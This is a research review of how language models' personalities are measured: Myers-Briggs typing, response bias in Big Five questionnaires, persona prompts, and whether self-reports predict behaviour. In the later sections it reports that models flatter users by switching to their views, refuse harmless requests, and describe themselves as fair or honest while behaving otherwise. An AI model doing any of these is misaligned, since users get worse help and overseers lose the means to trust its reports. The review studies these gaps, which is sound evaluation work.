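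ChatGPT's extraversion score in the Dortmund results is a real example. It averaged 51 with a standard deviation of 5.54, and ChatGPT came out as INFJ instead of ENFJ in four of the ten runs, compared with the 4.3 that the same calculation predicts. ChatGPT's other three scores were well away from the middle.

Myers-Briggs letters can also make a chatbot look more consistent than it is. ChatGPT's type stayed ENFJ when Huang and colleagues reversed the meaning of the rating numbers, shuffled the questions and reworded them. Its average scores also gave ENFJ in all eight languages they tested. But its intuition score ranged from 53 in Arabic to 73 in Spanish, and its judging score from 53 in Korean to 75 in French. Its thinking score in Korean was 49, so two more points would have made it an ENTJ. The stable type therefore does not contradict the shifts between languages seen in Big Five scores.

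In Pan and Zeng's test, each answer counts towards one letter of a pair, and the letter with more answers wins. ChatGPT gave 12 extraverted answers and 9 introverted ones, and 12 judging answers and 10 perceiving ones. Changing four of its 93 answers would have changed its type from ENTJ to INTP. The researchers also trained Bloom, a small open model, on more text from Chinese Wikipedia, and its type changed from ISTJ to INTP. The counts shifted by only one answer on each of three scales, but two of the scales were now tied, and ties on those scales are scored as N and P.

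A type adds no information to the four scores. It is easier to remember and to put in a prompt, but it leaves out how far each score is from the middle and how much it varies. Readers need both to judge whether another run would give the same type. The test also has no scale for emotional stability, one of the traits on which chatbots' Big Five scores differ most from people's.

### Prompting or training a model to be a type

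Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT to take on five types far from ENFJ, such as ISTP. Its type often changed, but not to the one they had asked for. The switch from E to I was the only single-letter change that worked consistently. When they told ChatGPT its result and let it try again, its scores moved towards the target by an average of only 3.4 points.

Pan and Zeng had more success changing ChatGPT's type in the same year. A role description changed it from ENTJ to INFP and reduced its extraverted answers from 12 to 1. The same approach hardly affected the answers of Bloom and Baichuan, two models with little or no instruction tuning. It is unclear why Pan and Zeng's results differ from those of Huang and colleagues, who also tried adding descriptions.

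Besta and colleagues wrote prompts for all 16 types and checked them by giving GPT-4o mini the 16Personalities test. The answers clearly separated extraverts from introverts, thinkers from feelers and judgers from perceivers, but separated sensing from intuition less clearly. The check was not very demanding, because the prompts included four example answers that fitted the requested type.

They also had GPT-4o play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player gains most by betraying a partner who cooperates. GPT-4o betrayed its partner in about 90 percent of rounds when the prompt gave it a thinking type, and in about 50 percent when the prompt gave it a feeling type. The prompts therefore affected more than questionnaire answers. But a model trained on popular descriptions of cool-headed thinkers and warm-hearted feelers could simply be acting out those stereotypes.

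In *Machine Mindset*, Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023) trained a separate version of a model for each Myers-Briggs type. They first had ChatGPT write pairs of answers to ordinary requests, such as one in a thinking style and one in a feeling style. To make an INFP, they trained the model on the introverted, intuitive, feeling and perceiving answers, and then on questions and answers in which an INFP describes its own personality. Finally, they trained the model to prefer one letter's answers to those of the opposite letter.

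Cui and colleagues report that the finished models matched their assigned types, but they show the questionnaire results only as charts, give no success rate, and call the results a reference point. The second stage teaches a model to describe itself as its assigned type, and the questionnaire also relies on self-description, so a match is weak evidence that anything else about the model has changed.

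### Compressed models, layer by layer

Many people run open models in compressed form, storing each internal number in 4 or 2 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) compared six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models at full precision with three compressed versions of each. Of the 24 versions, 19 were ENFJ and five were ENTJ. In three of the six models, compression changed the third letter.

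Fu and colleagues also looked at the probabilities of the seven possible answers at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Up to about layer 21 of 32, several neighbouring answers had similar probabilities. In the remaining layers, one answer became more likely than the others. They compare this to a person gradually forming a view of themselves. But the pattern may have little to do with personality, because in the lookback experiments on false-belief stories, the name of the drink also reached the last token only in the later layers.

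In another experiment, the researchers gave the layer that disagreed most with the final one 5 to 40 times the final layer's weight, and Llama's type changed several times. Because that weighting was so heavy, the changes are weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

When asked to answer as each of the 16 types, Llama-3.1-8B matched the requested type 7 times at full precision, 8 or 9 times with 4-bit compression and 5 times with 2-bit compression. At full precision, it failed on six of the eight sensing types, scoring as intuitive each time.

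At full precision, the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, stayed ENFJ whatever type the researchers asked for. Larger models were generally better at adopting a requested Big Five profile, but the prompts for those profiles described the traits in detail, and a type label may be a much weaker instruction.

### Letters based on writing style

In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) assigned Myers-Briggs types to 18 models without using a questionnaire. They gave each model one ordinary request for each pair of letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the letter based on the style of the answer.

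| Request | First letter of the pair | Second letter of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what a transformer model is | E: conversational, with analogies | I: concise and technical |
| Summarize the key events of the Apollo 11 mission | S: factual and chronological | N: about meaning and context |
| Should a self-driving car hit five pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger? | T: decisive, based on a principle | F: about the value of life, perhaps without choosing |
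| Plan three days in a new city | J: a day-by-day schedule | P: a flexible list of options |

Sixteen of the 18 models were ISTJ or ESTJ, including GPT-5 (ISTJ) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (ESTJ). All 18 were sensing types, although chatbots usually score as intuitive on questionnaires. The requests may have produced much of this result. Someone who asks for the key events of a mission wants a list, and someone who asks for a travel plan will probably welcome a schedule. With only one request for each letter of the type, the method can't separate a model's usual style from a sensible response to that request. Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.1 judged its own answers.

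Qwen2.5-14B's type depends heavily on the method. Pei and colleagues classed it as an ISTJ, but Fu and colleagues classed it as an ENTJ at full precision and an ENFJ when compressed. Both groups attribute the types they found most often to the training that turns a model into an assistant. Pei and colleagues suggest that this training rewards clear, logical and decisive answers, while Fu and colleagues suggest that it produces warm and supportive ones. Both explanations are plausible, but assistant training does little to support either result if it can explain both STJ and ENFJ types.

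A model's style can also change with the task. Tshimula and colleagues describe an experiment in which a separate program assigned types to a language model based on its social media posts. The program classed the model as ENTJ from its original posts and as INTP from its replies to other people's posts. The human participants got the same type in both situations.

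## Trait or answering habit

A respondent can answer a personality questionnaire consistently without having the trait it measures. Suppose a neuroticism test has four items, all similar to "I worry about things", and two respondents who never read them. One always marks 4 and the other always marks 2. Cronbach's alpha is then 1, its maximum, and one of them scores as much more neurotic than the other.

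If two of the four were reverse-keyed items like "I keep my cool", both respondents would score exactly 3. But many widely used tests have few or no such items.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues looked for this kind of response bias in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They gave the models the 50-item IPIP questionnaire and compared the answers with those of more than a million people who had taken it online. They reversed the ratings on the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average score on those items from the average on the forward-keyed items, where agreeing gives a high score.

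On this measure of the tendency to agree, someone who answers according to the content should score near 0, and someone who marks 5 for everything scores 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, which is very rare in people. Sühr and colleagues suggested that the models might have learned to agree because the human raters in training prefer agreement.

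### Separating the trait from the habit

Three models are too few to show how chatbots in general differ. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open and ten proprietary. They describe each rating with this equation:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's rating of item j, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale of 1 to 5). The respondent's trait level is θᵢ, its response bias is bᵢ, and εᵢⱼ is random noise. The sign kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A higher trait level therefore raises ratings of forward-keyed items and lowers ratings of reverse-keyed ones, while the bias shifts all ratings in the same direction.

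Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is the average rating of the forward-keyed items and R is the average raw rating of the reverse-keyed ones, before any reversal, then:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

The table applies these formulas to two invented respondents.

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 | 7.6/2 − 3 = 0.8 |
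| B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3 + 2.0/2 = 4.0 | 6.0/2 − 3 = 0 |

The forward-keyed items alone don't distinguish A from B. But A agrees almost as strongly with the opposite statements, so its trait level is barely above the midpoint. B disagrees with them, as someone with the trait would. The measure Sühr and colleagues used is exactly twice this bias toward agreeing, so GPT-4's score of 0.6 corresponds to a bias of 0.3 points.

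### Why the sign of the correlation matters

Meyer and colleagues calculated the correlation between F and R to find out whether trait or bias explains more of the differences within a group. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in neuroticism, because those who agree more with "I worry about things" will agree less with "I keep my cool". It is positive if they differ mainly in bias, because those who rate one set of items higher also rate the other set higher.

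This follows from the equation because, if trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. With enough items to make noise negligible, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, where ρ is the correlation between F and R.

The researchers used the IPIP-NEO, in which 40 to 60 percent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They gave the model each item in a fresh conversation, at a temperature of zero and without assigning it a character. The human answers came from an existing sample of 20,993 people.

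| Trait | Correlation of F and R in models | Correlation of F and R in people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84 percent, of the differences between models, but only 9 percent of those between people. Across all five traits, it accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 percent of those between people.

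The correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74 without the five models that gave the same number for every item. Trouble with words like "not" doesn't explain the result either, since leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 84 percent of any one chatbot's neuroticism score is bias. They also come mostly from small models. About half of the open models have at most 7.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the chatbots most people use.

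### The ten proprietary models

The proprietary models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, and included three versions of GPT-5.4. Their correlations were weaker than those of the open models but still positive, while those for people were strongly negative. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and Meyer and colleagues treat this result as descriptive.

These models' bias was typically about as large as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. This comparison favours the models, because random inconsistency makes an individual person look more biased than they are. Averaging over the whole human sample removes that noise, and the proprietary models were then consistently more biased than people.

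Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. Model size alone therefore doesn't explain why the proprietary models did better, and their training methods may matter more.

Some models were also biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training simply teaches models to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with almost 38,000 question variations, in which models leaned towards answering "No" in English. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable across similar questionnaires, so it isn't random noise, but they don't know what causes it.

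Their result doesn't account for the pleasant profiles that well-known chatbots get. A model that always gave the most pleasing answer would agree that it sympathizes with others' feelings and deny that it insults people. The equation counts those answers as trait, not bias, because they depend on the content of the items.

### Reliability that depends on the mix of items

Meyer and colleagues also tested whether response bias makes questionnaires look reliable. They added 24 tests of risk-taking to the five Big Five scales. The risk tests, which 1,507 people had already taken, included self-ratings and choices between gambles. In a gambling task, a model may tend to choose the option labelled A whatever it contains. The task is balanced against this bias if the riskier gamble is A in half of the problems and B in the rest.

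Suppose respondents differed only in their bias, with no noise. After the usual reverse-scoring of reverse-keyed items, two items keyed the same way would correlate at +1, and two keyed in opposite ways at −1. In a long test with a proportion p of reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items would be about (1 − 2p)². That is 1 if no items are reverse-keyed, 0.25 if a quarter are, and 0 if half are.

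The average correlation between items in the models' answers was 0.61 on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items and close to zero on balanced ones. Alpha reached 0.96 on some of the one-sided tests and fell to −0.52 on one balanced behavioural task. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the consistency of the answers was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

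The pattern also held in ten versions of the procedure, which varied whether the model could see earlier items, how the researchers read its answers, and the order of the options. Reversing the scale for every item doesn't help, because the bias still affects all the items the same way. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, but they haven't tested this.

A high Cronbach's alpha from a test with items keyed in one direction is therefore almost no evidence that a chatbot has a trait. A researcher could also change a model's profile by choosing mostly forward-keyed or mostly reverse-keyed items.

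### 244 models and one merged trait

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, first checked whether Big Five items are suitable for language models. They assessed five questionnaires and found that the original items, written for people, didn't describe models well enough, but adapted items could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

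Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. Meyer and colleagues divided the differences between models into trait and bias, and attributed 81 to 90 percent of those differences to bias. The two findings are compatible because the first figure is a share of all the variation in scores, while the second is a share of only the variation between models.

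Four of the five traits also had correlations of at least 0.92 with one another, whereas Big Five traits are only weakly correlated in people. A model that scored high on one of the four almost always scored high on the other three, so the questionnaire was measuring closer to two things than five.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning moved scores towards socially desirable traits. This is more direct evidence that training produces chatbots' pleasant profiles. On the MMPI-2, another personality test, *MindShift* (2025) also found a clear separation between models with and without instruction tuning.

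The shift might help explain why the traits merged. If models differ mainly in how far training has moved them towards desirable answers, their scores on several traits will rise together. Response bias could have a similar effect on a questionnaire with too few reverse-keyed items.

### One model in many roles

These findings seem to conflict with Serapio-García and colleagues' finding that some models' Big Five scores were reliable and valid. But their study compared a single model's answers across 50 assigned characters, while Meyer and colleagues compared different models that had no assigned character.

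The response equation shows how both results can be right. When one model plays many characters, its bias stays roughly the same while the trait levels change with the biographies, so most of the variation comes from the trait. Different models answering as themselves may have similar trait levels but different biases, in which case most of the variation comes from bias.

A questionnaire's reliability depends on how much its respondents differ in the trait. As an invented example, suppose bias and noise together have a variance of 0.1. If the trait has a variance of 1.0 among the characters, it accounts for 1.0/1.1, or 91 percent, of the variation in scores. If it has a variance of 0.02 among the models, it accounts for only 0.02/0.12, or 17 percent, with the same questionnaire and the same amount of error.

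Response bias also can't explain the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found on the IPIP-NEO. That questionnaire has nearly equal numbers of normally scored and reverse-scored items, so a shared tendency to choose high or low numbers would have lowered alpha.

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) varied both the character and the model. Seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, rated themselves on an ADHD scale from 0 to 36. They answered either without a character or as someone with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. The average self-ratings for the three assigned levels were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. The character explained 92.3 percent of the variance in self-ratings, and the choice of model explained 0.3 percent.

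The researchers had chosen very different characters and described their symptoms in the prompts, so the character was bound to affect the answers strongly. With three similar characters, its effect would have been smaller. Still, the experiment shows that a questionnaire can clearly distinguish the roles that models play while hardly distinguishing the models themselves.

Evidence that a questionnaire is valid for chatbots assigned a character doesn't support ranking chatbots by the scores they get without one, because nobody has shown that the questionnaire measures differences between the chatbots themselves.

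### Do the characters have human-like traits?

Even when one model plays many characters, its answers don't always have the same structure as people's. Sühr and colleagues had three models answer the BFI-2 as 100 characters, taken from the same source that Serapio-García and colleagues used, and did not find the five human factors. GPT-4's answers showed only traces of the human pattern, in which items group into five factors and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items load in opposite directions. The answers of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed even less of it.

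Yet the average alphas for the three models ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, which psychologists would normally accept. A model with one factor for each trait also fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, though neither fit was good. Dividing each trait into its usual three parts improved the fit for people but worsened it for GPT-4. Differences in the models and questionnaire length may explain why Serapio-García and colleagues got better results.

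More recent experiments with assigned characters have found similar problems. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that when 37 models answered work questionnaires as different characters, an average of 67 percent of subscale pairs were too closely related to count as distinct. For example, a model given a hardworking character tended to rate it highly both for doing its own tasks and for helping others.

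Results also depend on which characters the model simulates. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), simulated characters took the HEXACO test, which measures six traits in humans, but their answers formed ten coherent factors. With a less diverse set of characters, the factor for honesty and humility disappeared.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested models without self-ratings in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They used prompts and training to strengthen one of 24 traits at a time in three models, then had another model score the written answers for all 24. When they trained models on example answers, the changes in the other traits had a correlation of 0.32 with those predicted from human personality research. Some changes went the opposite way. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it less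 agreeable. Traits in a language model seem to be connected in a partly human way, even when the models don't rate themselves.

### Are the models simply alike?

The differences between models may be small because the models really are alike, since developers train chatbots on much the same text and reward similar answers. If several rooms were at exactly the same temperature, their thermometers would differ only because of measurement error, but the rooms would still have a temperature. Similarly, a group of chatbots could all be highly agreeable even if agreeableness explained none of the differences between them.

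This explanation fits large chatbots with similar, pronounced profiles better than it fits the small models. Most of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested had trait levels near the midpoint. A model whose answers don't depend on the content of the items would also score near the midpoint, so these models may be alike only in having no clear profile.

The questionnaire could also be missing real differences between models in qualities it doesn't measure. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) therefore had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how emotionally arousing or concrete each word was. They separated each model's general preference for high or low numbers from its reactions to particular words.

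On average, 16.9 percent of the variance came from reactions specific to one model. The share ranged from 4.8 percent for how pleasant a word was to 34 percent for its association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other scales than from another model's. This is good evidence of stable differences that response bias can't explain, though an unusual view of a word is not a personality trait.

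In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things that chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. About half of the rating items were reverse-keyed. The answers from 25 models formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. These factors reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and each had an alpha of at least 0.93. None of the factors correlated reliably with a Big Five trait.

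Questions written for chatbots can therefore find consistent differences in how models describe themselves. But some of these differences may depend on the format of the questions. Contreras also wrote items that described a situation and offered four possible responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items, even when both were about the same tendency.

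## Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

Even in people, a broad trait only weakly predicts what someone will do on one occasion. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, write that the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20. At a correlation of 0.20, if both follow bell curves, about 56 percent of people who score above average on the trait are also above average in the behaviour, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

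A trait describes how someone usually acts across many situations, so a low correlation with one act doesn't make the trait meaningless. Questions about the act itself predict it better than questions about the trait. In people, the correlation between intending to do a particular thing and doing it is about 0.47, which raises the 56 percent to about 66 percent.

Researchers have two ways to check whether chatbots' questionnaire answers correlate with their behaviour. They can compare different chatbots to see whether those that describe themselves as cautious act more cautiously. They can also run one chatbot many times with slightly different settings, to see whether it acts more cautiously in the runs where it describes itself as cautious. Han's and Kocielnik's groups mainly compared runs of the same model, while Contreras compared different models.

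### Scores before and after instruction tuning

Han and colleagues first gave the Big Five Inventory and a test of self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals, to six small open base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered every item 27 times, three times under each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

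The tuned versions typically scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness, and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly. Han and colleagues report that variability fell by about 40 percent for the Big Five and 45 percent for self-regulation.

The tuned models' scores were also correlated with each other more as people's are. For example, high neuroticism was associated with low self-regulation in the tuned models, while the base models showed no reliable link between the two. Some of the change may reflect response bias, which accounts for most of the differences between small models. But a psychologist who saw only the questionnaires would probably conclude that tuning had given these models something like a personality.

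### Four tests of conduct

To test whether the scores predicted behaviour, Han and colleagues adapted four psychological experiments and gave them to the six tuned models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B.

| Behaviour | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | How many cards it chooses |
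| Social bias | Pairs names associated with two social groups, such as Black and White people, with words like "good" and "bad" | How strongly the pairings favour one group |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions, half of them altered to include invented things, and rates its confidence twice | Whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether the two ratings agree |
| Flattery | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion | Whether it switches to the user's view |

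Many of the links between traits and these behaviours have an expected direction, based on research in humans. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, and agreeable people are more inclined to go along with others.

About 24 percent of the links between the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent at the usual threshold, so the two had some connection. But only 52 percent of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, so using human findings to predict a model's behaviour from its scores would work about as well as guessing.

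The larger models came somewhat closer to the human pattern. Counting all links, statistically significant or not, 64 percent ran in the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance, and one such result among the 12 models studied is not very surprising.

The test was hard to pass because a tuned model describes itself in nearly the same way on every run, and much of the remaining variation is probably random. Random variation in a score can't predict behaviour, even if the average score describes the model well.

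### An agreeable persona

Han and colleagues then deliberately created larger differences by telling the models to be agreeable or self-controlled. They used three styles of prompt and checked whether they could tell from the questionnaire scores, or from the behaviour, that a model had received the instruction.

Self-rated agreeableness predicted whether a model had been given the agreeable persona. Han and colleagues highlight a coefficient of 3.95, which means that each extra standard deviation multiplied the odds of that persona by e^3.95, or about 50. The matching coefficient for flattery was 0.03, a factor of 1.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Even the largest flattery coefficient among the three prompt styles, 0.32, corresponds to a factor of less than 1.4.

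The self-control persona likewise raised the models' self-ratings of self-regulation without reliably changing how many cards they turned over. Their self-ratings of conscientiousness rose even more, while those of agreeableness and openness fell.

These results seem to conflict with experiments in which assigned traits showed up in social media posts and in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results may differ because the prompt bears more directly on some tasks than on others. A model can easily display an outgoing character in a post about its weekend. It is less obvious that an agreeable character should abandon its view of a moral dilemma, since a kind person can disagree politely. The persona did not affect every behaviour that psychologists associate with the trait, but it may still affect some of them.

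Gregory Serapio-García, whose study found some models' questionnaire scores reliable, warns that a chatbot can call itself agreeable and still behave aggressively in a task. He gave this warning in the study's 2025 announcement by Gates Cambridge, a scholarship programme at the University of Cambridge.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

Kocielnik's group, which includes most of the same researchers, suspected the earlier test might have failed for reasons unrelated to the models. Big Five items are very general, and each model had filled in the questionnaire and done the tasks in separate conversations. The new study varied how general the items were and whether the questionnaire and tasks were in the same conversation.

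For more specific questions, the researchers used the Theory of Planned Behavior, from social psychology. In this theory, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. Its questionnaires are about a particular action in a particular setting. A Big Five item might be about whether the respondent is cautious, while the specific version is about whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game.

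The experiment tested eleven models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on the same four behaviours as before. Each model was tested under 54 conditions, which differed in temperature, random seed, system prompt and which of two contrasting policies the questionnaire asked about, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The questionnaire gave no hint that a task would follow, and the task did not mention the questionnaire.

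When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across risk-taking, flattery and honesty. This is within the range of 0.25 to 0.50 that Kocielnik and colleagues give for human intentions. Big Five scores predicted behaviour no better than before, and the best trait for each of these tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Across all four tasks, the researchers checked 88 combinations of model, task and trait and found three significant correlations, two of them in the wrong direction. About four would be expected by chance.

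Models differed widely around the average of 0.40. With the bias task included, Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.75 and Qwen 235B 0.72, but Phi-4 averaged −0.11 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.53. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers about honesty correlated at −0.73 with its behaviour, so better self-descriptions went with worse behaviour.

In the bias task, this reversal was the general rule. The more firmly a model stated its intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its pairings were (correlation −0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. They therefore count the negative correlations as agreeing with theory and leave the task out of the 0.40 average, which would fall to 0.25 if it were included. That may be reasonable as psychology, but a developer who used the questionnaire as a safety check would tend to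 get more reassuring answers when the model was more biased.

### Moving the questionnaire to another conversation

People don't normally give a chatbot a questionnaire before using it. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the temperature, seed and system prompt the same. The last column of the table shows how closely a model's behaviour in the separate conversation matched its behaviour when the questionnaire was in the same conversation, where 1 is a perfect match.

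| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Flattery | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The link for flattery disappeared entirely when the questionnaire was no longer in view. The models still described themselves similarly, with a correlation of 0.59 between their answers about flattery in the two arrangements, but they behaved differently. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it, so the questionnaire had been working as a mild instruction. For instance, a model that has just rated statements about avoiding losses may play the next card game more carefully.

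The link between professed fairness and social bias persisted because the models' word associations hardly depended on the conversation. Training had apparently fixed them firmly. Kocielnik and colleagues think that training also produced the professed fairness, which would explain why it stays connected to the associations when neither can influence the other.

Honesty is the most encouraging case, because most of the positive link between questionnaire answers and behaviour remained. Kocielnik and colleagues still call this result provisional. For other tasks, they could correct for a model's general habits in using the scale by comparing its answers about opposite policies, but the two honesty policies are not true opposites. This matters more for honesty because the "behaviour" consists of confidence ratings, which are much like questionnaire answers. A setting that made a model choose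 higher numbers could affect both.

In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour, at 0.65 and 0.66. Llama's correlation was higher than in a single conversation, where it was 0.38, and the researchers' explanation does not predict a rise. The correlation for Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14, although Han and colleagues had found that this model matched the human pattern better than any other.

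Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model 30 character descriptions in place of the varied settings. This made self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But where a model's self-descriptions had lacked a positive correlation with its behaviour, the characters didn't produce one. The correlation for flattery rose only to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its chatbot a character may therefore find that the chatbot consistently describes itself in character but doesn't reliably act that way.

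### A questionnaire about chatbots' own habits

Both studies used theories about people, so the gap between answers and behaviour could still come from asking chatbots the wrong questions. Contreras's five-factor questionnaire avoids this problem because its items describe chatbots' own habits. It was also highly reliable, and the 25 models that took it clearly differed in how they described themselves.

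To sample the models' behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, four for each factor, that invited behaviour related to that factor without requiring it. Each of the 25 models answered each request five times, which gave 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also acted as judges, and each scored every answer except those from its own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

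| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences for the questionnaire to predict. The questionnaire mostly failed to predict them, with an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. The uncertainty range, from −0.07 to 0.18, rules out a moderate average link.

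Noise in the human ratings is only a small part of why the correlations are low. If a set of ratings has a reliability of r, even a perfect predictor can't be expected to correlate with it at more than about √r. The reliabilities ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so the highest correlation to expect is between about 0.56 and 0.79. Most of the observed correlations are far below that.

The failure to predict guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, is the most informative, because people rated guardedness more reliably than any other factor. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers placed it slightly below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it about two standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

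Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71 percent of the highest value possible given the ratings, though with only 25 models the uncertainty range runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words (a correlation of 0.12), but they made somewhat more unrequested offers of further help (0.35), so the score may reflect unwanted extras better than length.

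Twenty requests are a small sample of what people ask chatbots, and a model could be guarded in situations that none of them covered. Counting only the four requests written for each factor didn't improve the result, however. The average correlation was 0.01, based on very few ratings.

Contreras suggests that training teaches a model to describe itself coherently as a helpful assistant, without making its other text match that description. This would explain how a model's questionnaire answers can be consistent and still fail to predict its behaviour, since the model only has to learn one self-description and repeat it.

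### Rating what chatbots write

Researchers can also rate a chatbot's ordinary answers instead of asking it to describe itself. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents an open software toolkit for measuring the personality traits that models exhibit. The toolkit was partly a response to concern about the wordy, emoji-filled style of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. It is meant to make such changes in personality easier to see.

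A larger project, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, rates whole dialogues. Ten models took part in 48,540 simulated conversations, six per model for each of 809 measures, and a model judge scored each conversation for a specific behaviour. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 percent of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1 percent.

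ImpactBench measures whether a chatbot is good for its users, not its personality, but its results show that models can differ clearly in how their behaviour is rated. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart at avoiding undesirable behaviour and 15.9 points apart at showing desirable behaviour. Rankings changed with the user's age and the weight given to each measure, so even behaviour ratings don't produce one fixed profile.

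Model judges make this work practical, since no team of people could easily read tens of thousands of conversations, but their ratings have biases of their own. In Contreras's study, the judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges' ratings largely reflected length, while people apparently considered whether an answer was longer than it needed to be.

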